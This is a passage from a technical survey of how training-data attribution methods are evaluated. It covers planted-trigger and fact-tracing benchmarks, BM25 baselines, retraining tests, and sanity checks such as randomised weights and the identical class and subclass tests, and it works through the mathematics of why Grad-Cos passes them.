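Recall at 10 is 0.375 by one definition and 1.00 by the other. Query A looks better on MRR, but the first 14 results contain all four planted examples for B and only two for A.

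The number of planted examples can also limit the score. If a query has 83, at most about 12% of them can appear in the top 10, however good the method is. Setting the cutoff k to the number of planted examples avoids this, because a perfect ranking then scores 1.

### A trigger in handwritten characters

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard proposed a planted-example test to replace LOO retraining, which they had found unstable. They added a trigger, a pattern that normal images lack, to 100 MNIST training images of 0 and relabelled them as 1. They also added the trigger to 100 test images of 0. If a model classifies one of these test images as a 1, it presumably learned to do so from the poisoned training images. They set up the same test with the letters A and B from CoMNIST.

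They trained 20 models on each poisoned dataset and averaged each method's scores over the models. Then they compared the average influence of the poisoned training images with that of the clean images in each class. On MNIST, every method gave the poisoned images the most influence. On CoMNIST, only Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn did. The influence function, Grad-Dot and representer points failed, even though representer points had been among the most consistent methods across seeds.

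Comparing group averages is a more lenient test than measuring recall. Suppose a method gives every poisoned image a score of 2. It gives ten of the roughly 500 clean 1s a score of 50 and the rest zero, so the clean 1s average about 1. The method passes because the poisoned images have the higher average, even though its ten top-ranked images are all clean.

A method can also pass this test without doing any attribution. A program that searches the training set for the trigger would find every poisoned image, even if the model had never learned the trigger.

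### Tracing facts in language models

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples from which a language model learned a particular fact. They looked for facts that a pretrained model did not know, then fine-tuned the model on sentences stating those facts.

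The first dataset, FTRACE-TREX, uses real facts from Wikipedia. Each training example is a sentence with a name masked out for the model to fill in. The dataset has about 1.56 million examples and 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 supporting examples per query. Scoring every example took too much computation, so each method ranked a small set of candidates that always included that query's supporting examples.

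Akyürek and colleagues used BM25 as a baseline. BM25 is a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the model, yet it beat every attribution method on FTRACE-TREX, even after the researchers tuned which checkpoints and layers those methods used.

They suggest two reasons for this. The pretrained model may already have come close to predicting some of the facts, which leaves little for fine-tuning to change or for an attribution method to detect. The queries also share many words with the supporting sentences, which helps a keyword search.

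Their second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, removes both advantages. It has 5,000 invented entities, each with four names, so "entity-3300" in a query may be "MMMCCC-entity" in a training example. The facts link entities at random, so the model can't have known them or inferred them from other facts. Attribution methods were much more competitive with BM25 on this dataset, especially when the wording varied.

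*FASTTRACK* (2024) reports a similar weakness in BM25 on real facts. When the experimenters paraphrased the FTRACE-TREX queries, BM25's precision and recall both dropped sharply. BM25 can also retrieve text that contradicts the query, because a contradiction uses mostly the same words. TracIn also missed examples that supported a fact but phrased the question and answer differently.

### Do the documents that state a fact change the model most?

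All these scores assume that the right answer is a document that states the fact. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, using a language model with eight billion parameters that they had trained on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated the fact.

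The larger pool of candidates made the task far harder. TRAK's MRR fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors per query to 0.001 when it ranked every sentence. Chang and colleagues attribute this largely to TRAK's use of the margin instead of the loss, and to outlying examples with large gradients. Their method, TrackStar, did much better than TRAK, but BM25 was still better at finding sentences that state the fact.

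The tail-patch test measures a retrieved sentence's influence by training the final model on that sentence alone for a single step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The result is averaged over the ten top-ranked sentences, each tested separately. By this measure, the sentences TrackStar retrieved had more influence than sentences known to state the fact. TrackStar's raised the probability by an average of 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for the sentences stating the fact and 0.41 for those retrieved by BM25.

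Tail-patch takes far less compute than retraining, but it favours methods like TrackStar, a corrected form of the gradient dot product, because that dot product estimates the effect of a single training step, which is what tail-patch measures. Using gradients doesn't guarantee a good score, since TRAK also uses them and the sentences it selected slightly lowered the probability. A sentence may also have little effect at the end of training because the model already knows the fact, even if it learned the fact from that sentence much earlier. The model was trained on C4, so some of the Wikipedia sentences may never have been in its training data.

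When Chang and colleagues searched C4 itself, many of TrackStar's top-ranked passages stated the fact. Others seemed to support the answer indirectly, by reinforcing common names or the kind of answer that a type of question usually has. The overlap between influential passages and passages that state the fact grew with model size and the amount of training. No one had labelled C4 for these facts, so a second language model judged which passages stated them. In a manual check, its false positive rate was 13% and its false negative rate was 11%.

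Retraining gives stronger evidence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 300 million weights on FTRACE-TREX and chose 50 facts it had learned. The dataset marks 11,522 training examples as supporting these facts. They used each ranking to choose the same number of examples to delete, then retrained with several seeds. Models retrained with nothing deleted answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly on average. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

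| Examples deleted | Share of supporting examples deleted | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All marked as supporting | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| Top of BM25's ranking | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Top of EK-FAC's ranking | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
| Top of TRAK's ranking | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| Top of Grad-Dot's ranking | 8% | 7 | 3.1 |

Deleting every supporting example barely lowered accuracy. EK-FAC's ranking contained few of these examples, but deleting its top-ranked examples lowered accuracy more than three times as much. Some of that drop was general, because accuracy also fell on other facts of the same type. The ranking apparently included examples that teach the model what sort of answer to give, much like the indirect support that Chang and colleagues saw in C4. Park and colleagues had found a similar mismatch on FTRACE-TREX, where BM25 retrieved far more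 of the supporting examples than TRAK did, but deleting TRAK's top-ranked examples lowered accuracy more.

The supporting examples may still have taught the original model these facts. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model can learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. A model retrained without the direct statement could learn the fact from such a sentence instead. Because the model's answers could have causes other than the supporting examples, low recall on FTRACE-TREX is weak evidence against an attribution method.

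### Repetition, distractors and dilution

To rule out other sources, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), in which every fact is invented. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on two kinds of task:

- **Functions.** Each made-up function always returns the same made-up value. The documents describe it in styles such as tutorials and test files, and the queries use a phrasing that none of the documents contain.
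- **Routing rules.** Each rule sends a category of objects to one of two queues according to a single property. For example, a suitcase goes to the Birch queue if it has a red strap. The queries describe new objects in new words.

They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. In one version of the function task, they also added a distractor for every document, a single line in the exact format of a query but about a different function.

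Yu and colleagues confirmed that the models had learned the material. With at least five documents per function and no distractors, accuracy was 100%. Models given one document per routing rule did little better than guessing, so they left those models out of the attribution tests. The table gives recall for 50 facts, with k equal to the number of documents per fact. The last two columns are averages over different numbers of documents.

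| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions, 50 documents each | Functions with distractors | Routing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| TRAK, less compression | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TRAK and EK-FAC did worse when there were more documents per function, and Yu and colleagues conclude that repetition makes attribution harder. But the model also saw each document fewer times. In the runs without distractors, training always lasted about 1,000 steps, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per function and only four times when there were 50. Much of TRAK's decline also came from compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers, its recall at 50 documents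 was 0.51 instead of 0.07.

They trace the low recall to what they call dilution. A document has roughly 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only a few of them state the fact. Most methods use the average loss over the whole document, so those few tokens barely affect the score. The usual loss, −log p, makes this worse by shrinking the gradient of any token that the model already predicts well. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), and show that

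gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) · gradient of the negative log-odds

If the model gives the token that states the answer a probability of 0.99, the usual loss multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01, whereas it multiplies the gradient of an irrelevant token with a probability of 0.5 by 0.5. The same shrinkage makes wrong labels hard to detect once a network has memorised them.

The second change is to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one model trained with distractors, Grad-Dot's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with this change alone, to 0.35 with the new loss alone, and to 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. Routing rules remained difficult, and EK-FAC had the best average recall on them, at 0.55.

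Distractors caused trouble partly because they are short. Each has about 12 tokens, so averaging over tokens divides its score by a much smaller number than it does for a full document. With the new loss, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised Grad-Dot's mean recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85.

The new loss also helped in the retraining test on FTRACE-TREX. The drop in accuracy grew from 8 to 40 points for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC and from 7 to 22 for Grad-Dot. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference. These larger drops are better evidence than the gains in recall, because they show that the new scores find examples the model depends on.

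Ranking a distractor highly may not always be a mistake. Each distractor ends in the same value as the function it is paired with, in the exact format of the query, so training on it could make the model more likely to give that value. Models trained without distractors answered at least as well, so the distractors were unnecessary. To find out whether they had any effect, one would have to remove only the distractors that share a value with the query and retrain the model.

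BM25's near-perfect recall shows a weakness in the benchmark. The function's name appears in both the query and every document about the function, so searching for the name is enough. Yu and colleagues call for datasets where text overlap is not a reliable shortcut. But BM25 trailed gradient-based methods on another benchmark, DATE-LM.

### Invented articles with misleading near-copies

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to remove that shortcut. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then made further versions of each:

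- paraphrases, which keep the facts but change the wording
- camouflaged versions, which hide the facts in an article on an unrelated topic
- anti-documents, which keep the topic and most of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the test questions

They trained nine language models, each with between one and eight billion weights, on this text and asked each model five short questions per article. They also asked the questions in disguised forms. A method succeeds if its top ten includes any version that contains the answer. Anti-documents can also be in the top ten, but they never count as correct.

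Li and colleagues compared eleven kinds of text search with two methods of their own. One, SteerFuse, combines text search with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal activations for each document. The other is a ranker trained on answers with known source articles and tested on other articles. The table gives recall at 10, averaged over the nine models. The text-search column uses the best of the eleven searches for each model and form of question.

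| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Key words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Framed as role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

Disguising the question lowered every method's recall, so a test with only plain questions would overstate how well these methods work. On plain questions, the ranker did best when its only inputs were the text of the question, the answer and the documents, so its success there is not evidence that it detects influence. Features from inside the model helped most when key words had been replaced.

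Some failures may come from the test rather than the methods. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models answered correctly, and a wrong answer may have no source among the articles. The training text also included the altered versions and, apparently, the anti-documents. If a model repeats a changed fact from an anti-document, that document is the real source, but the benchmark counts a method as wrong for identifying it.

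Li and colleagues did not test any gradient-based methods or retrain the model without the source articles. They caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but does not establish that the document caused it.

### Strong causes and repeated ones

Planted causes are often much stronger than natural ones. K and Søgaard put their trigger in 100 of about 1,000 MNIST training images. In CATT, fine-tuning changed the models so much that their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% to between 19.7% and 33.9%. A fact in ordinary pretraining data may appear in only a few passages among hundreds of millions. A method that finds the planted documents may therefore miss natural causes.

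A training example that strongly affects a model can also be harder for an attribution method to find. After 200 passes over a document, a model predicts most of the document's tokens with near certainty, so the usual loss gives those tokens almost no gradient. A method that fails on such a model might do better on a fact the model has only partly learned.

A document can also be in the training data without affecting the model. When 50 documents describe the same function, CATT counts all of them as causes, although the model may have learned the function from the first few. Exact LOO scores could then be near zero for every document, as with the duplicate photographs of a fish, and so have poor recall even though they are correct.

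Retraining with all 50 documents removed would show whether the model needed them as a group. Sindlinger and colleagues include a check like this in their tests, but it can't show what each document contributed. That would take many more retrained models, which planted examples are meant to avoid. Quirke and colleagues' software, for example, includes a retrieval test with invented facts for models too large to retrain many times. Given the results on FTRACE-TREX, a high score on such a test is good evidence that a method finds relevant documents, but weak evidence that deleting those documents would change the model's answer.

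## Sanity checks: randomised models and matching classes

A keyword search did very well on several planted-example tests without using the model. Sanity checks are quick tests for faults such as ignoring the model. One check replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, and a method passes if its attribution scores change. In another, a method passes if the training example it ranks highest has the label that the model predicted. Neither check requires retraining or knowing which training examples mattered.

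### From saliency maps to training examples

The first of these checks comes from work on saliency maps, which explain an image classifier's prediction by highlighting the pixels that matter to it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that some of these maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple tool that marks sharp changes in an image and uses neither a model nor training data. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing whether or not the network used the outline. They proposed two tests:

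- **Random weights.** Compute the map for a trained network, then for the same network with random weights. They randomised all the layers together, one layer at a time, and cumulatively from the output layer down.
- **Random labels.** Shuffle the training labels and train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

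A method fails if its maps stay much the same. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

For some methods, the result depended on how the experimenters compared the maps. Maps from two methods that multiply gradients by pixel values still showed the bird after randomisation, because the pixels had not changed. The Spearman correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between measures for one of its saliency methods. After the last three layers of an image classifier were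 randomised, the Spearman correlation was still about 1.00, but a measure of structural similarity fell to between 0.45 and 0.56.

### Ranking the training set with an untrained model

Hanawa and colleagues adapted the random-weights test to training examples:

1. Train a model and score every training example for one test example.
2. Score them again with an untrained model of the same architecture.
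3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. It should be close to zero.
4. Average the correlation over many test examples.

The experiments used six datasets: MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 images, questions (TREC), news items (AGNews) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). They covered 13 combinations of dataset and model, with a logistic regression and at least one neural network for each dataset. Each combination had ten runs, and each run used a random part of the data for training and a draw of 500 test examples.

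They compared 14 ways of scoring training examples. Five, including the influence function, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, use gradients. The other nine measure how similar two examples are, by distance, cosine or dot product, in one of three representations: the raw input, the network's last hidden layer or all its hidden layers together.

Similarity between raw inputs had a correlation of exactly 1 because it does not use the model, so it is the equivalent of the edge detector here. All five gradient methods passed, with average correlations between −0.08 and 0.06 on every combination.

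The results for hidden layers were less clear. Cosine similarity over all hidden layers had a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST but 0.02 for a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. Hanawa and colleagues failed this method because one that ignores the model on even some datasets can mislead. But they passed cosine similarity over the last hidden layer, even though it had a correlation of 0.60 on Segment. The test has no fixed correlation above which a method fails.

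A high correlation on MNIST may also reflect the digits more than the method. The training image with the most similar pixels has the predicted label 94% of the time. An untrained network largely preserves which images resemble each other, so a method could reasonably give similar attributions for trained and untrained networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test results for saliency maps also depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomisation test before, but it passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label.

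### The identical class and subclass tests

The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example for a test example has the label the model predicts for that test example. The score is the success rate over many test examples. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which applies the test to a newer method, notes that random scores would succeed 1/C of the time with C equally common classes.

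The identical subclass test is harder to pass:

1. Assign the dataset's original classes at random to two new classes, A and B.
2. Train a model to tell A from B, without showing it the original labels.
3. For each test example the model classifies correctly, check whether the top-ranked training example has the same original label.

For instance, cats and frogs might both be in class A. If the method ranks a frog as the top training image for a cat, it passes the class test but fails the subclass test.

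The table gives the average success rates for some of the methods. The Fisher kernel is an influence function with a different matrix in place of the Hessian, and relative influence is the influence function normalised to a cosine.

| Method | Random weights | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
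| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Fisher kernel | Passed | 0.226 | 0.180 |

Hanawa and colleagues conclude that only Grad-Cos did well on all three tests, and recommend it for explanations that show similar examples.

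The averages cover slightly different sets of models, because logistic regression has no hidden layers and the influence function took too long to compute on MobileNetV2. Success rates also varied a lot across models and datasets. The influence function's success rate on the class test was 0.86 for logistic regression on TREC but 0.09 for a convolutional network on MNIST, where random scores would get 0.10. Grad-Cos was not always the best. On the subclass test with MobileNetV2, it scored 0.54, while cosine similarity over all hidden layers scored 0.71.

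A subclass score also needs the right baseline. If five of CIFAR-10's ten original classes go into each new class, a method that always finds the right new class but otherwise picks at random will score 0.20. Grad-Dot scored between 0.20 and 0.24 with the three CIFAR-10 models, so it was little better than chance at picking the right original class within the new class.

Users often see several training examples, so Hanawa and colleagues also ran stricter versions of the tests in which all of the top ten had to match. Grad-Cos still passed the class test at least 84% of the time on every combination. On the subclass test with CIFAR-10, it passed between 1% and 6% of the time, so its top ten images for a cat would nearly always include some other kind of animal or object.

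### A few large gradients dominate the dot products

The methods that did badly all use dot products, and a dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. If the test gradient and a training example's gradient both have length 1 and point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the example gets a Grad-Dot score of 0.9. A second example, whose gradient has length 20 but is almost unrelated to the test gradient, with a cosine of 0.05, gets a score of 1.0 and ranks higher.

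Hanawa and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the influence function, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot selected only training images whose gradients had extremely large norms, although very few training images did. The same images ranked highest for many different test images, regardless of the test image's class.

Dividing by the gradients' lengths often solved the problem. For a network trained on AGNews, it raised the influence function's success rate on the class test from 0.24 to 1.00. But for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the rate only rose from 0.10 to 0.12, so long gradients can't be the whole explanation there. The same change raised the Fisher kernel's success rate on that network from 0.20 to 0.93.

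Whether these top-ranked images are mistakes depends on what the scores are for. A training step on an example with a large gradient changes the model more than a step on a typical example. Grad-Dot can therefore be right that such an example has a large effect on the test loss, even though a user would find it puzzling.

One test headline reported a poll in which John Kerry had widened his lead in California. The training headline that the influence function ranked highest was about the death of a Greek judo athlete. Grad-Cos returned one about a poll that put George Bush ahead of Kerry, which reads as a far better explanation. But the cosine similarity of the raw inputs, which doesn't use the model, returned the same headline as Grad-Cos.

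### Why Grad-Cos finds the right class

Hanawa and colleagues explain the success of Grad-Cos with a linear softmax model, which is logistic regression for any number of classes. The model has one row of weights per class, multiplies each row by the input x to get a raw score, and converts the raw scores into probabilities. The residual r is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the example's label. The gradient of the loss for the weights of class c is

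gradient for class c = r_c · x

so the whole gradient consists of copies of x, each multiplied by one entry of the residual. The dot product of two such gradients separates into two factors, and so does the cosine:

Grad-Dot(z, t) = (r(z) · r(t)) · (x(z) · x(t))

Grad-Cos(z, t) = cos(r(z), r(t)) · cos(x(z), x(t))

The label determines the signs in the residual. The entry at the label is a probability minus 1, so it can't be positive, and every other entry is a probability, so it can't be negative. If two examples have the same label, the signs of their residuals match in every entry, so the cosine between the residuals is never negative.

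For example, suppose the model gives a test image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. If the label is "cat", the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

| Training image | Probabilities | Residual | Cosine with the test residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.87 |
| Dog | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) | −0.84 |

The dog would need a negative input cosine to get a positive score. Two residuals with different labels can have a positive cosine only if the model gives a lot of probability to the same third class in both cases.

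Hanawa and colleagues measured the same quantity in their convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that the residual cosine matters there too. On the subclass test, however, ranking by the residual cosine alone did no better than chance. A cat and a frog that are both in class A have the same label, so a method can't tell them apart by their residuals and has to use the rest of the gradient.

In the linear model, "the rest" is the input. The subclass test uses two classes, so every residual is a positive multiple of (−1, 1) or (1, −1). The residual cosine is therefore exactly 1 when two examples have the same label and −1 when they have different labels, however well the model is trained. Among training examples with the predicted label, Grad-Cos ranks only by raw input similarity.

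The published subclass test scores for logistic regression on MNIST were 0.98 for Grad-Cos and 0.96 for the cosine of the raw pixels. On CIFAR-10, they were 0.39 and 0.31. One would expect Grad-Cos to have this small advantage if it works as a similarity search that leaves out the wrong class.

### An untrained model can pass the class test

The residual formula also shows what happens before any training. An untrained classifier gives every class a probability close to 1/C. With exactly equal probabilities, the residual is 1/C − 1 at the label and 1/C everywhere else. Its squared length is

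(1 − 1/C)² + (C − 1)/C² = (C − 1)/C

Two examples with the same label have identical residuals, so their cosine is 1. For two different labels, the dot product has two entries where one residual is negative and the other positive, and C − 2 entries where both equal 1/C:

2 · (1/C) · (1/C − 1) + (C − 2)/C² = −1/C

Dividing by the squared length gives the cosine:

cosine for different labels = −1/(C − 1)

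With ten classes this is −0.11. If no input has a negative entry, as with ordinary pixel values, the input cosine can't be negative. Every training image with the predicted label then scores at least zero, and every other image scores zero or less. The top-ranked image therefore always has the predicted label, as long as at least one training image with that label overlaps the test image.

So Grad-Cos passes the identical class test even on an untrained linear model. The model's predicted label is arbitrary, but the explanation will agree with it. Grad-Cos also passes on poorly trained models. The logistic regression that Hanawa and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified only 35% of test images correctly, and Grad-Cos had a success rate of 1.00 on it.

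The last layer of a deep network follows the same formula, with the activations of the layer below in place of the input. In many common designs, those activations are never negative. The gradients of the other layers also affect the cosine, so an untrained deep network may not pass every time.

Independent evidence that the label is easy to read from a gradient comes from *iDLG* (2020), a privacy study of what someone can learn from the gradients people share when they train a model together. It shows that the last layer's gradient for a single example reveals the label, because only the weights for the labelled class have a negative gradient. This follows from the loss function, so it also holds for an untrained model.

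Hanawa and colleagues report the class test only for trained models. Running it on untrained models too would show how much of the 0.996 comes from the labels alone.

### Changing the label can be enough to pass the random-weights test

Grad-Cos also passed the random-weights test. This looks odd for the two-class linear model, where Grad-Cos scores depend on the weights only through the label that the model predicts for the test example. It can pass because the test averages correlations over test examples. The correlation is 1 when the trained and untrained models predict the same label, since the rankings are identical, and −1 when they predict different labels, since every score changes sign. The two models agree about half the time, so the average is close to zero.

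Something similar probably happened with more classes. Hanawa and colleagues give each test example its predicted label, but their definition leaves open whether the untrained model uses the trained model's prediction or its own. Suppose both models used the same label. Grad-Cos would then tend to put the training examples with that label first in both rankings. If the rankings had nothing else in common, the correlation would be

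ρ = 3(C − 1)/C²

which is 0.27 for ten classes. The measured average for logistic regression on MNIST was −0.03, so the untrained model most likely used its own prediction.

The correlation may therefore be low mainly because an untrained model predicts different labels. Using the same label for both models would remove this effect. Reporting the spread of the correlations would also help, because a mix of values near 1 and −1 can average to zero. The small role of the weights may also explain why Grad-Cos was so stable across seeds in K and Søgaard's two-class experiments.

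### Must the most influential example have the same label?

In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, K and Søgaard argue that tests of this kind are misleading. They begin with a related check, the identical instance test, in which the test example is a copy of a training example and a method passes if it ranks that training example first. But deleting that training example may hardly move the decision boundary. In their diagram of a two-class problem, deleting a different point close to the boundary moves the boundary a lot, and can change the loss on the test example much more.

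The influential point in the diagram seems to belong to the same class as the test point, so the example does not contradict the class test. K and Søgaard argue against the test separately, on the grounds that a model needs examples of both cats and other things to recognise cats, and both kinds can matter equally. A training image of a dog can then be the most influential one for a prediction of "cat".

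Koh and Liang explain a model's classification of a fish image with three training images, the third of which shows a dog. This explanation passes the ordinary class test because the top-ranked image is a fish, but it fails a stricter version that requires all three images to match the class. If the dog image really helped the model classify the fish, the stricter test rejects a correct explanation.

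Hanawa and colleagues had in effect already answered this objection. They present the class and subclass tests as minimum requirements for plausibility, and only the random-weights test as a requirement for faithfulness. They also limit their claims to explanations that justify a prediction by showing similar examples, excluding those that show harmful or contrasting examples.

They also justify the subclass test by what users would accept as an explanation. One person may accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, since both have eyes, and another may not, but both would accept another cat. They assign the classes to A and B at random so that no method benefits from fitting a particular grouping.

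They acknowledge that any explanation will fail the subclass test if the model doesn't distinguish between the subclasses. To check whether their networks did, they plotted the internal activations. The subclasses formed fairly clear clusters on MNIST and TREC but only vague ones on CIFAR-10 and AGNews. An attribution method could therefore score low on CIFAR-10 and still be correct, because a network that recognises animals by features that cats and frogs share may well have learned to classify cats from pictures of frogs.

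The two papers conflict less than it seems. The objection is correct about influence, but the tests were designed to measure something else. In practice, people may mistake a recommendation about plausible explanations for one about finding causes.

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) extends the class test to language models and treats the result as a measure of an attribution method's accuracy. It checks whether the top-ranked training texts come from the same task or dataset as the test text, or have the same safety label. The reasoning for using safety labels is that harmful training data is more likely to lead to harmful output. On FLAN, a collection of tasks, the paper's method, AirRep, scored 86.4%, compared with 50.6% for GTE-Small, a general-purpose model for comparing texts. But a good text classifier could also find training texts from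 the right task without any information about what the language model learned from them.

### Noise passes, and faithful explanations can look bad

The random-weights test has also been criticised, though as a test of saliency maps and not of training-data attribution. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared it with a test in which they blurred the image patches that a map marked as most important and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided Backpropagation did badly in the random-weights test, as it had for Adebayo and colleagues, but in the blurring test it clearly beat several gradient methods that had done better under randomisation. Binder and colleagues offer two main explanations.

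One problem with the model randomisation test is that noise passes it easily. A saliency map of random values is unrelated to any other map, so it appears to change completely when the model's weights do. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which helps gradient-based maps pass. Training-data attribution has the same problem. If a method assigns random scores to training examples, the expected correlation between its scores for the trained and untrained models is zero, which is a perfect result on this test.

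Second, randomising some layers leaves part of the model working. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged, and found that the raw class scores before and after were still strongly correlated. A faithful map should stay similar if the model's behaviour does. They also proved that features with large activations below the randomised layers will probably still contribute strongly to the output.

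This second problem matters less for the version with training examples, because Hanawa and colleagues compared the trained model with one whose weights were all random. But the architecture and data stay the same, so some agreement between the rankings can be legitimate.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they recommend using the test only to check whether the weights have an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, an average correlation of 0.01 is no better than one of 0.06.

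### Scores from untrained models can be useful

If attribution scores from an untrained model were worthless, it would be a bad sign for a trained model's scores to resemble them. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tested whether scores computed with random weights are useful, to see whether people could skip training. The experiments covered logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST, and a ResNet-9 trained to tell cats from dogs.

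The scores did better than chance on three of the tests in the previous sections:

- **Linear datamodeling score.** TRAK, TracIn and the influence function all had an LDS above zero. TRAK did best and improved as it combined more untrained models.
- **Mislabelled examples.** The same three methods had an AUC above 0.5 when 10% of 1,000 labels were wrong, and TRAK again did best. Representer points were close to chance on both this test and the LDS.
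- **Removal of top-ranked examples.** On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all four methods flipped more predictions than random deletion did.

The formula for the linear model suggests why the first and third results are possible. With equal probabilities for all classes, Grad-Dot becomes

score for equal labels = ((C − 1)/C) · x(z) · x(t)

score for different labels = −(1/C) · x(z) · x(t)

This amounts to a search for similar inputs with the same label, much like the similarity search that did well in Singla and colleagues' removal tests.

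The same formula makes the results on mislabelled examples harder to explain. An example's score for itself is ((C − 1)/C) times the squared length of its input, whether its label is right or wrong. Grad-Dot with an untrained linear model therefore can't find wrong labels, and neither can TracIn with the single checkpoint these experiments used. The AUC above 0.5 may partly be luck, because with 100 wrong labels and 900 right ones, an uninformative ranking has an AUC that varies by about 0.03 around 0.5.

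TRAK has a better chance because it compares each gradient with those of the whole training set. An image of a 3 labelled as an 8 is an unusual combination, so its gradient can stand out even if the model has learned nothing.

GPT-2 gave a similar result, although it was pretrained rather than random. TRAK scores computed before fine-tuning on Wikipedia text predicted the fine-tuned model's behaviour with an LDS of 0.18, compared with 0.16 for scores computed afterwards. Keeping the top 60% of the training text by either set of scores led to about the same loss, which was lower than the loss from keeping a random 60%.

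These results weaken the case for requiring a correlation near zero. If scores from an untrained model partly predict the effect of retraining, accurate scores from a trained model may well agree with them somewhat. The results also show that scoring above chance on the LDS or the removal test is not evidence that a method uses what the model learned. Running the same method with random weights gives a better baseline than chance and takes little extra work.

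### What a pass and a fail prove

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the randomisation checks for saliency maps as necessary but not sufficient. When attributing to training examples, whether a method needs to pass these checks depends on what its scores are for.

A correlation of 1 on the random-weights test means the trained weights do not affect the ranking. Such a ranking can't explain why two models trained on the same data disagree about a test image, or help debug either model. It can still identify images whose removal changes the prediction, as Singla and colleagues' similarity search did. A correlation between 0 and 1 is harder to interpret, because the agreement could come from the method or from real similarities in the data.

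Passing the randomised-model test shows at most that a method doesn't completely ignore the model, since even random scores pass. Another method that passes scores each training image by its pixel similarity to the test image and flips the sign if the training image's label differs from the model's prediction. This method would also score perfectly on the class test and, on MNIST, do about as well as Grad-Cos on the subclass test. For a two-class linear model, it is identical to Grad-Cos. It can pass all three tests while giving the same explanation for any two models that predict the same label.

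If a method fails the class test, users will see explanations that seem to contradict the prediction. That is a good reason not to show them these training examples as similar examples, but it isn't evidence that the examples had no influence. The reason for the failure is still worth investigating. If the same few training examples rank first for every prediction, their gradients probably have very large norms, and retraining without them would show whether they matter as much as their scores imply.

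## Whether the tests agree on which method is best

Every test has weaknesses that can let a bad method pass or a good one fail. These weaknesses would matter less if the same attribution method did best on every test, because they would be unlikely to all favour the same method. Checking whether the tests agree requires running several of them on the same methods and models.

### Two benchmarks from 2024

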